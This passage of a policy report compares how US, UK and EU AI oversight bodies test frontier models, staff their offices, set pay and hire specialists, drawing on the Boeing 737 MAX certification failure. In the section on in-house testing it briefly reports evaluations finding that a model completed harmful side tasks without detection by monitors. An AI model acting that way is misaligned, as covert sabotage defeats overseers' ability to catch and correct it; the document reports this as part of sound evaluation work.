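The cheapest alternative to government testing is to let companies test their own models under a regulator's supervision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used a similar arrangement for decades. It approves aircraft designs but authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Flying became extremely safe under this system, so it deserves serious consideration as a model for AI.

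The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX failed. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, found in 2019 that separate groups in the agency had received information about the software in fragments. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Its office for supervising Boeing had about 45 people, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500.

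Boeing also had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, but nobody told the agency.

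The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement without the faulty sensor that could cause it. In a real failure, the sensor would also set off several other alarms in the cockpit, so pilots in the simulator had an easier problem to diagnose than the pilots who crashed. This made the test results falsely reassuring. A regulator needed someone who understood the aircraft well enough to notice what the simulation had left out.

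But the FAA did have engineers of its own, so the case is only partial evidence that in-house experts prevent disasters. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

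Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the company employees who act for it, and it has to review the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical design feature before it lets the manufacturer certify that feature. It seems reasonable for an AI regulator to delegate a great deal of testing too, if it first examines the assumptions that matter most. This would be harder for AI, because aircraft engineers have agreed standards, while AI developers are still working out how to test their models.

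### Auditors, contractors and advisers

Private auditors would be more independent of a developer than its own employees are. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI would license such auditors, which the draft calls "independent verification organizations". Transformer points out that the draft would not force developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. Developers could also choose lenient auditors, unless CAISI was able to recognise poor work and withdraw an auditor's licence.

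How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the real level was. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors reported much more accurately, and the factories polluted less.

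So good rules can remove much of the conflict of interest in private auditing, which weakens the claim that an overseer can't buy expertise from outside. But someone has to check the auditors by repeating their measurements. This is fairly easy for pollution, but repeating an AI evaluation takes people who could have done the original one. An overseer that used licensed auditors would therefore still need some specialists of its own, though fewer.

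Contractors who work for the government don't need to please a developer. IFP's $84 million annual budget for a fully equipped CAISI includes about $7 million for contracts and grants. IFP also expects other agencies to help with tests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It would leave most tests of general ability to the industry, which already does them well, but thinks CAISI should run and review some.

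The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal responds to a June 2026 executive order that has the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standards for dangerous models and decide which models meet them. The research centres could catch mistakes, while government agencies would keep the final decision. But the centres rely on those agencies for their income, so they might be reluctant to contradict them. An extra review would also take some of the time before a model's release.

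The EU has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported in August that the panel had recently held its first meeting. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the office a formal alert about a model it thinks may pose a serious risk. A panel like this gives a small office access to a far wider range of experts than it could afford to employ. But it only advises, so it cannot easily replace employees. Officials still have to frame the questions, get the evidence from the company and decide what to do with the answer, and they may have to defend that decision in court.

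### Objections to in-house testing teams

Experts hired from AI companies may bring the companies' outlook with them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and the director whom the White House removed after four days had been a researcher at Anthropic. AISI's staff have repeatedly found faults in the companies' safeguards, but this is only partly reassuring, because companies want to hear about jailbreaks so that they can fix them. A shared outlook would be more likely to make staff overlook other questions, such as whether a company should build a particular model at all. An agency can reduce the risk by also hiring people from universities, the intelligence services and other regulators. In September 2025 AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, as its interim director.

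Small government teams may also end up repeating what companies have already done. AISI, for example, found that Mythos 5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's own tests showed much the same. Both AISI and Irregular, a private security firm, found that GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5. A second opinion from someone with no product to sell is useful, but a team with limited time shouldn't spend most of it this way. AISI also tried to study how Mythos 5 behaved when given impossible tasks, but it could not reach a confident conclusion, partly because it ran out of time.

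Repeating a test is more useful when the results disagree. AISI found that Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks without detection, while Anthropic found that it was worse. Anthropic thought differences in the tasks and monitoring probably explained the disagreement. If so, both results could be right, and an overseer relying only on the company's tests would have underestimated the risk.

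Good generalists can manage outside experts quite well when there is time to hear both sides and the experts agree on methods. Judges decide cases on the evidence of rival specialists, and ministers routinely make decisions about medicine or defence without being doctors or engineers. AI overseers often have neither the time nor the agreed methods. A generalist who had to choose between AISI's and Anthropic's findings on hidden tasks would mostly have to go by reputation. An oversight body still doesn't need specialists in every post. Generalists can negotiate access, write contracts and explain findings to ministers, and they may be better at it than specialists.

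### Which work has to stay in-house

An overseer's own staff should decide what to test and what result would count as dangerous, because whoever makes those choices largely determines the outcome. They should also judge whether the evidence from a company or contractor supports its claims. Both tasks require people who have recently run evaluations themselves, so the staff need to keep their skills current by repeating a sample of outside tests. Repeating tests also discourages careless or dishonest work, and preferably the outside testers should not be told in advance which tests will be repeated.

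Government staff should also provide emergency advice, because a government may need an answer within hours and could not rely on a contractor who also works for the company involved. They should also handle work that combines secret intelligence with unpublished details of a company's model.

Other organizations can do much of the remaining work. Companies can run most tests of general ability, and contractors can write test software or operate computers. Universities and national laboratories are better suited to long biological studies. Outside teams can also search for jailbreaks, although AISI's results are a good reason to keep at least a small team for this inside government.

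An office that mainly commissioned and checked other people's tests could probably manage with a few dozen specialists. One that tested every major model itself would need closer to the 80–150 technical staff in the CAISI+ proposal. Hiring only generalists would save more money, but the office then could not reliably tell when its auditors, its advisers or the companies were wrong.

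## Staffing and pay at the American, British and European oversight bodies

CAISI and the AI Office seem to have far fewer technical staff than their work requires, while AISI has about as many as the Federation of American Scientists recommended for an enlarged CAISI. Low pay, the usual explanation, accounts for less of the shortage than one might expect, because AISI's highest technical salary is almost the same as the highest ordinary salary in the US federal government.

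### What counts as a staffing gap

An office can be short of staff because it has vacancies, because it never had enough posts, or because its employees have the wrong skills. Suppose an office needs N specialists and has money for P posts. It has filled F of those posts, S of them with people who have the right skills. Its staffing gap is then:

N − S = (N − P) + (P − F) + (F − S)

On the right-hand side, N − P is the number of missing posts, P − F is the number of vacancies, and F − S is the number of employees whose skills don't match the work.

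Higher pay helps to fill vacancies, but it can't create missing posts, because those depend on the office's budget. If the budget is fixed, higher salaries mean fewer staff. Mismatched skills are hard to see from outside because official headcounts include all staff, whatever their skills. The number of specialists an office needs is also uncertain, because most estimates come from think tanks and politicians who want larger offices.

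CAISI is short of staff mainly because it has too few posts. The AI Office also has too few posts and has left some of its most important ones vacant for long periods. AISI has no obvious shortage of staff, but its leaders worry about keeping the people they have.

### CAISI

CAISI has six teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Three test models for particular dangers: one covers hacking, another chemical and biological weapons, and the Agent Security team studies how attackers could hijack AI agents. The Frontier Assessment team tracks the general abilities of American and foreign models. Applied Systems measures how AI performs in real use, and Partnerships manages agreements with companies and helps write voluntary standards. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI seventeen tasks.

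At the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, an earlier NIST notice about carrying out the Action Plan, had invited a wide range of AI experts to become employees or guest researchers. NIST gives no reason for the halt, but CAISI's appropriation has not grown since 2024, so it probably has little money for new posts.

NIST's careers page gives no headcount either. The agency's 2027 budget request works out at about $550,000 for each additional technical post. At that rate, CAISI's $10–15 million a year would support 18 to 27 technical staff, or three to five for each team. The number could be higher, because guest researchers and staff on loan may cost CAISI little. The CAISI+ proposal called for 80–150 technical staff, about 50 to 130 more than this estimate.

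CAISI has also lost people. Lawfare described reduced capacity there when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that staff had left. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months in the job, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has also been acting director since. In October, The Information reported that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The federal government would keep their expertise, but the three could be more than a tenth of CAISI's technical staff, and senior staff are the hardest to replace.

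### AISI

Britain recruited well-known people first. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, co-founded the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and now chairs AISI. Jade Leung left a job leading OpenAI's governance team that year to become AISI's chief technology officer, as Markson recounts in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined that December as a research director and began work the following April. Researchers often choose a job partly for the colleagues, so these appointments probably made it easier to recruit junior staff.

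AISI grew quickly after that. An early description by the AI Security Institute mentions more than 30 technical staff. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute's *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees, but that figure probably covers only the technical staff.

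Hogarth told Transformer that AISI's founders deliberately freed it from much of the usual government bureaucracy so that it could work like a startup. AISI also obtained some exceptions to normal recruitment practice. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that it has piloted one called "Class Approvals", which allows quicker hiring while keeping the normal standards for interviews and oversight. Wallich thinks that some well-meant civil service practices, such as hiding candidates' names from assessors and giving every candidate the same panel assessment, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills.

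Staff growth at the AI Security Institute (AISI) has slowed since 2025, and its *Careers* page lists no open technical roles. AISI may have reached the size it wants or run out of money for new posts, and neither would suggest that specialists refuse to work there. With more than 100 technical staff, it is already within the range that the CAISI+ proposal set for an American office. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), AISI has had a permanent director again since August 2026, when Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who helped to set up the institute, took the job.

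### The AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 employees in autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, Transformer reported. By spring 2026 it had just over 140, around 20 fewer than planned. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the spring figure in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on models like Anthropic's Mythos. More than 40 of the 140 worked in the AI safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

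Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for judging whether a model can hack, but a specialist in it may never have evaluated a frontier model, so the AI Office could have a skills gap that its headcount does not show.

The office has attracted some strong researchers. The first member of the safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the RAND research institute, and others came from Google and AISI. The office had more trouble filling senior posts. In autumn 2025 the safety unit had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The European Commission announced Alessandro Abate's appointment as adviser about 20 months after that deadline, just as the office's enforcement powers took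 effect.

In July 2026 the office invited applications for about 40 more posts, to be filled during 2027. Some are for technology specialists, who would test models and investigate companies, and the rest are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists most of them at Function Group IV, the highest group for contract staff. A contract lasts one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and on the seven-year budget that begins in 2028, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. Successful applicants go into a database, from which the office can invite them to tests and interviews when a post opens.

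Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units combined. Both figures come from advocates, but they don't seem excessive, because AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no law to enforce, while the AI Office also needs lawyers and investigators.

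Growing from the safety unit's roughly 40 people to 160 by the end of 2030 would take about 26 extra people a year. This starting point is imperfect because staff in the compliance unit also supervise general-purpose models. The office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, so the pace looks achievable if few people leave. But if those 27 have the same six-year limit as the new contract staff, the office will have to replace them in 2030, the year it is supposed to reach full size.

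### The pay gap

The table compares published pay at the three offices with pay at AI companies. The company figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay. Mahmood (2026) cites it in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

| Job | Annual pay | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|
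| US federal employee, highest ordinary salary (2025) | $195,200 | $195,200 |
| The same, with the largest permitted bonuses | $250,600 | $250,600 |
| AISI, lowest technical level | £65,000–75,000 | $87,000–101,000 |
| AISI, highest technical level | £145,000 | $195,000 |
| AI Office, jobs advertised in 2025 | $55,000–120,000 | $55,000–120,000 |
| Software engineer at an AI company, median | over $500,000 | over $500,000 |

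An engineer on the median company package earns more than two and a half times as much as the best-paid ordinary federal employee or AISI researcher, and at least four times as much as anyone in the jobs the AI Office advertised in 2025. The Commission's July 2026 call gives no salaries, so those advertisements are the best available guide to what the new recruits will earn.

These ratios probably understate the pay gap for the people oversight bodies most want, because the median covers software engineers and leading AI researchers usually earn more. Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn packages worth more than $1 million a year. Mahmood also mentions a reported Meta offer of $1.5 billion, but very few people have received offers of that size, so they are a poor guide to what an office would have to pay a good evaluator.

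Federal agencies can pay specialists more than the top salary of $195,200 by adding an annual bonus of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with permission from the government's personnel office. On the top salary, a 25 percent bonus brings total pay to $244,000. A 50 percent bonus would bring it to $292,800, but total pay can't normally exceed $250,600, which is about half the company median. The personnel office could lift that limit for some AI jobs by designating them as critical positions.

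The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff more than ordinary civil service salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. Its *Expression of Interest* advertisement lists five levels, the highest with a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The allowance makes AISI's salaries competitive by British government standards, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base. At the highest level, that contribution is about £21,600 a year, whereas the same percentage of the full £145,000 would be about £42,000.

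An older AISI advertisement, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, had the same £145,000 ceiling. AISI has since raised the base salary by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. This improves the pension a little, but inflation has reduced what the top salary can buy.

Taxes narrow the pay gap between AISI in London and the AI Office in Brussels. AISI's top salary is roughly £89,000 ($119,000) after income tax and national insurance. AI Office employees pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and keep a larger share of their salaries. Taxes do much less to narrow the gap with the AI companies.

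### Company shares and conflicts of interest

The company median from Levels.fyi includes shares and bonuses as well as salary. If half of a $500,000 package were salary, the federal maximum would be only about $55,000 below that salary. Most of the gap in total pay would come from the shares, which a government office cannot offer.

Someone who leaves an AI company usually forfeits any shares not yet earned, and conflict-of-interest rules can make it hard to keep the rest while working for the government. A US criminal law bars federal employees from working on an official matter that would directly affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or a child under 18. In many agencies, an employee can comply by staying out of a few decisions. This would hardly work at CAISI. A specialist who owned shares in Anthropic could not test Anthropic's models, and testing OpenAI's could also pose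 a conflict, because a bad result could make the Anthropic shares more valuable. Mahmood lists the need to sell such holdings among the reasons AI experts hesitate to join the government.

The sale can cost far more than the cut in salary. Suppose an engineer sells $1 million of shares before joining CAISI, and the shares then triple in value over two years. The engineer has given up $2 million, or about ten years' pay at the federal maximum. Federal employees who have to sell can often postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but this does not replace the lost growth.

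Hogarth faced this choice in Britain. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce, to avoid a conflict of interest. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that the company could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. That is a 225-fold increase, though an early investor would have gained less because issuing new shares dilutes existing stakes. Hogarth called his decision to sell "expensive" but right.

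Few people could have predicted such a rise, and an employee who sells their shares is also protected if the company fails. But the people with the most recent experience of building frontier models are likely to own the most shares in the companies that build them, so the rule costs most for some of the people an oversight body would most like to hire. Relaxing the rule would be hard to defend, because an employee who could make millions from a favourable test result would have a stronger reason to be lenient than the private auditors governments are trying not to depend on.

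In its July 2026 call, the AI Office also warns applicants about conflict-of-interest rules. A recruit may have to sell shares to take a job guaranteed for only a year, and the office's pay makes that choice harder.

### What else attracts or deters specialists

The offices also differ in whom they can hire, where people work and what those people can do there.

| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
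| Citizenship for technical staff | American | Almost any | EU member state |
| Workplace | Washington or San Francisco, in person | London or six other British offices, partly from home | Brussels |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legally enforceable since August 2026 |

Citizenship rules probably make a large difference to hiring. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and CAISI can't employ them. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, who leads its team for attacking models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose London over San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

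Security clearance limits the value of this openness. AISI's ordinary clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Some jobs need no clearance, but Wallich notes that experts who have not lived in Britain long enough can't share what they know in classified meetings. A foreign researcher who finds a dangerous flaw might therefore be unable to attend the meeting about what intelligence agencies know of it.

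The AI Office can hire only EU citizens with a good knowledge of a second EU language. It also faces political pressure to balance the nationalities of the 27 member states, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this was more likely an unspoken wish than a formal requirement. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that the pool of European AI specialists was very small and that many had moved to the United States. Others preferred cities such as London or Paris to Brussels. So the AI Office might have struggled to fill its posts even with much higher salaries.

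A sense of mission attracts some people. According to The New York Times, many AISI employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that coordination on AI was important and short of people and money. But these accounts describe only people who accepted the job. Nobody has published how many people turned AISI down or how many of them cited pay, so it is hard to tell how many more would make the same choice.

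Access to unreleased models is another attraction, which AISI advertises prominently. This attraction has weakened somewhat since the interruption in autumn 2026 and Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI's researchers also don't learn how companies train their models. Some research still requires a job at a company, but perhaps less than company researchers assume. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), Irving recalls expecting to give up technical safety research when leaving DeepMind for government, and calls that expectation a "bad take". Irving found much more room for independent research outside a company than there had seemed to be from inside.

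Mahmood argues that the American civil service lacks prestige and feels slow and complacent to many engineers. In 2018, federal technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. Mahmood also blames diversity programmes for putting technical experts off. Those programmes can't explain much of the shortage in 2026, because the Trump administration ended them a year earlier and CAISI's problems continued.

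Government jobs traditionally make up for lower pay with greater security, but jobs at the three offices are less secure than most. Congress has not yet written CAISI into law, and its leadership has changed repeatedly. The AI Office's new contracts start at one year and can't exceed six. Company jobs may be no more secure, but an engineer who has earned several million dollars can more easily afford to lose one.

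### Short "tours of duty"

At the July 2026 House hearing, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it was difficult to recruit people to government, especially testing experts who could easily earn more elsewhere. FedScoop reports that he wanted CAISI to attract highly talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to other work.

A short tour in government makes the pay cut easier to accept. An engineer who spent two years at the federal maximum instead of earning $500,000 a year would give up about $610,000 before tax, not counting any growth in the value of shares. Short tours also bring in people with recent knowledge, which matters a great deal in AI testing. Some AISI employees already describe their jobs as a government tour of duty.

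Short stays require constant recruitment. An office with 100 technical staff who stay for an average of two years must hire 50 people a year to avoid shrinking, compared with 25 if they stay for four. New employees also take time to learn the office's tests and how it works with companies and intelligence agencies, so a shorter stay leaves fewer productive months. Someone who expects to return to an AI company may be reluctant to offend it.

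Mahmood attributes the federal government's recruitment problems to low pay, slow and rigid hiring, rules that require people to sell shares, and a working environment that engineers find unattractive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also finds that federal hiring rules make it difficult for the Commerce Department to recruit technical specialists quickly and keep them. Mahmood points out that agencies can already fill many AI jobs through a faster procedure called direct-hire authority, and that attracting suitable candidates is the greater challenge.

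Among other remedies, Mahmood proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay ranges, as the Pentagon can already do for some specialists. Twenty experts would make a big difference to an office of CAISI's size, if Congress provided money for them. Mahmood also suggests expanding the new Tech Force, a programme that places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years.

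Another proposal, a part-time reserve for the Pentagon, would let engineers work for the government up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. This could help an agency install AI software, but it would work badly for CAISI because the law on financial conflicts also covers part-time government employees. An engineer who still worked for OpenAI could not properly test OpenAI's models or those of its rivals.

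### What AISI's record shows about pay

AISI's top salary is about $195,000, almost the same as the federal maximum of $195,200 that applies at CAISI, and both offices recruit specialists whom AI companies also want. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and CAISI perhaps two dozen, a difference that the pay ceiling can't explain. Much of the difference comes from AISI's larger budget of £66 million a year, which pays for more posts. AISI's open citizenship rules and early support from the prime minister probably helped to fill them.

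The comparison has limits. AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so an AISI researcher may give up less than an American counterpart would. A salary of $195,000 is also far above normal civil service pay in Britain, while many senior government lawyers and doctors in Washington earn about as much. AISI also hired its first researchers when few other organisations offered similar work. A second office offering the same terms might find that many of the people willing to accept lower pay already work at AISI.

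Pay still matters at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its job advertisement *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* lists pay, reward and retention among the top priorities of the institute's director and chief technology officer. The job involves developing unusual forms of reward and helping AISI compete for "globally scarce talent". Creating the post suggests that a sense of mission isn't enough to keep everyone the institute wants. Wallich adds that rigid promotion structures frustrate British officials, so some may leave because they can't advance, even if they can accept the salary.

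Some staff leave for reasons other than pay. Irving left AISI for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco area and start a non-profit for AI alignment research, and a higher salary might have made no difference. Irving also wrote that government bureaucracy had become less of an obstacle because AISI's good results had persuaded officials to give it more freedom. If that is typical, an office's early successes make later recruitment easier, and an office that starts with too few people may struggle to catch up.

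The AI Office is the hardest case to judge because it has several disadvantages. It pays less than AISI, excludes most of the world's specialists, and takes so long to hire that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025. Better pay, a longer contract or a job in London might each have kept them.

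Raising salaries would be fairly cheap for AISI. An extra £50,000 a year for each of 100 technical employees would cost £5 million before pension contributions, or about 8 percent of its budget. Persuading the rest of the government to accept civil servants on £195,000 would be harder. For CAISI, an extra $100,000 per technical employee would raise the cost of a post from about $550,000 to $650,000. Without a larger appropriation, the number of technical staff it can afford would fall from between 18 and 27 to between 15 and 23.

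## How long it takes a government to hire a technical specialist

An office that gets money for more posts still needs months to fill them. In fiscal 2024 the average US federal hire took 101 days, according to MeriTalk, and a job that requires a high-level security clearance can take twice as long. Agencies usually choose a candidate roughly on schedule but then lose several weeks before that person starts work.

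### One federal hire, step by step

Suppose a manager at a science agency wants to hire an engineer to test AI models, and the job is in the competitive service. The hiring model published by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, allows 80 days from the manager's decision to fill the job to the engineer's first day. The table is based on OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap* and combines some neighbouring steps.

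| Step | Days allowed | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and request the post | 2 | Hiring without a need or a budget |
| Check the job description and choose a test | 6 | Paying the wrong grade, or testing irrelevant skills |
| Write and post the announcement | 2 | Giving jobs privately to friends or allies |
| Receive applications | 10 | Shutting out people without inside knowledge |
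| Rate and rank applicants | 16 | Favouritism and unqualified candidates |
| Interview and choose | 15 | People who look better on paper than they are |
| Make a tentative offer | 3 | Legal errors in the selection |
| Start the background check | 10 | Dishonest or dangerous employees |
| Make the official offer | 2 | Hiring before the checks allow it |
| Prepare for the first day | 14 | Leaving the recruit no time to give notice |

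Approval comes first because an agency may employ only as many people as Congress has paid for. Approval often takes longer than two days. Since October 2025, a committee in each agency has also had to approve every vacancy the agency fills. Managers hesitate to hire when Congress has not passed a budget. *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024) cites 47 stopgap funding laws between fiscal 2010 and 2022, which lasted from 1 to 176 days. CAISI was working under another stopgap law in early December 2026.

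The job description sets the engineer's duties and grade, and therefore the pay. If the existing description is out of date, revising it can add weeks or months to hiring. Descriptions of AI jobs are likely to go out of date often because the work changes quickly. OPM is writing standard descriptions for the most common federal occupations, but testing frontier models is not one of them.

The public announcement and the ranking of applicants are the main defences against patronage. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, people got federal jobs largely through political or personal connections. The act replaced this with open competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Today, human resources staff first check whether applicants are eligible, which usually means being an American citizen, and then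 whether they are qualified. They rank those who pass and send the hiring manager a list, called a certificate.

This stage has often worked badly for technical jobs. In about 90 percent of competitive announcements open to the public, agencies relied only on a résumé review and a questionnaire in which applicants rated themselves, so a modest expert could easily rank below a confident beginner. In fiscal 2024, 12 percent of hiring managers chose nobody from their list, and 39 percent of those managers were not satisfied with anyone on it. By that point in OPM's model, 51 days have passed, and the agency has to look again.

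In May 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using self-ratings to rank applicants and to include at least one technical or alternative assessment. Agencies should find better engineers with a good coding test, but someone has to write and mark it. The administration also added four essay questions for most jobs. One asks how the applicant would advance the president's priorities, which is hard to reconcile with a process meant to keep politics out of hiring.

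The manager then interviews candidates and chooses one. Agencies have wide discretion at this stage and may hold one interview or several. Human resources staff then check that the selection was legal and make a tentative offer, which depends on the background check. The last two weeks give the engineer time to leave another job.

### Where the extra three weeks go

The Federation of American Scientists' figures divide the 101-day average at the point where a candidate accepts the offer. OPM's model can be divided at the same point:

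Model: 54 days + 26 days = 80 days

Actual: 55 days + 46 days = 101 days

Agencies choose someone in almost exactly the time the model allows, and nearly all of the overrun comes between the accepted offer and the first day. This assumes that the 55 days end when the candidate accepts a tentative offer. If they end at the official offer instead, agencies are 11 days ahead of the model at that point, then take 46 days to complete a step that should take 14.

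The average covers every kind of job, so it may not fit AI specialists well. As an average of completed hires, it also leaves out searches that ended without one. Agencies also use different start and end dates. The Department of the Interior, for example, reports one figure to OPM that ends when a candidate accepts the tentative offer and another that ends on the first day of work. *The watchdog gets watched* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's finding that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits other agencies for Congress, left some data out of its own hiring-time figures and was inconsistent about when hiring began.

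The US government has been trying to cut its hiring time to 80 days since at least 2010. Federal News Network's *Hiring times down, but still not fast enough* describes a fall from roughly 180 days to just over 100 within one year. In October 2010, agencies were about 20 days over the goal, according to Federal News Network's *OPM plan cuts hiring time* (2010). In fiscal 2024, they were 21 days over it.

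### Background checks and clearances

Every new federal employee goes through vetting, but only some need a clearance, which is permission to see classified information. Investigators check the person's record, finances and foreign connections, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to trust the person. This protects against spies and people a foreign government could bribe or blackmail.

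The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* puts the usual wait for a clearance at two to six months or more. More recent official figures fall within this range. In the first three months of 2026, vetting took an average of 85 days for Secret-level jobs and 148 days for Top Secret-level jobs, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which oversees federal vetting, has set targets of 40 and 75 days.

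Both averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, so people with relatives or business interests abroad, including many AI researchers, should expect to wait longer. Averages that include every case are much longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, based on data that officials presented to a committee on industrial security. The investigation took 97 of those days and the adjudicator's decision took 126.

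The statistics are not very reliable. *DCSA Processing Times*, an article on another recruitment site, reports that GAO found errors in 36 of the 42 timeliness figures it sampled, and that officials first published the Secret average for late 2025 as 104 days and later as 92. But errors of that size would not change the general picture, and GAO has found that agencies miss their goals in nearly every phase of the process.

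Most new employees start work before the final decision, while the full investigation continues. The agency can allow this by making a "preliminary determination" based on fingerprints, clean forms and a few quick checks. In spring 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 11 days for jobs at the Secret level and 24 days at the Top Secret level. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80 percent of people undergoing vetting can start after a preliminary determination, although only about half of agencies had supplied data.

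For the engineer in the example, early approval makes a very large difference. Suppose the job requires a Top Secret clearance, and the agency takes the average 55 days to reach an accepted offer and allows 14 days for notice at the end:

Waiting for the full decision: 55 + 148 + 14 = 217 days

Starting on a preliminary determination: 55 + 24 + 14 = 93 days

The engineer could begin on unclassified tests, which make up much of CAISI's work, but would need at least an interim clearance to read intelligence about how another country might use a model. An interim clearance gives access until the final decision, with limits on the most sensitive material. The Institute for Law & AI found that agencies use interim clearances unevenly, perhaps because officials overestimate the chance that the final clearance will be denied.

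Clearing a recruit is fastest when they already hold a security clearance. Within the Defense Department, accepting an employee's existing clearance takes about two days. This favours candidates from the armed forces, intelligence agencies and defence contractors, few of whom have worked on frontier AI.

Vetting has become faster since 2025. The average investigation for high-risk jobs fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026, excluding the slowest tenth. Officials credit part of the progress to automation. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official describing AI that makes very small decisions and then passes the matter to a person. The "months to hours" claim can apply only to parts of the work, because the average high-risk investigation still took 82 days that spring, counting every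 case. The backlog of unfinished investigations had also started to grow again, from about 100,000 to at least 121,000.

### The faster routes and their limits

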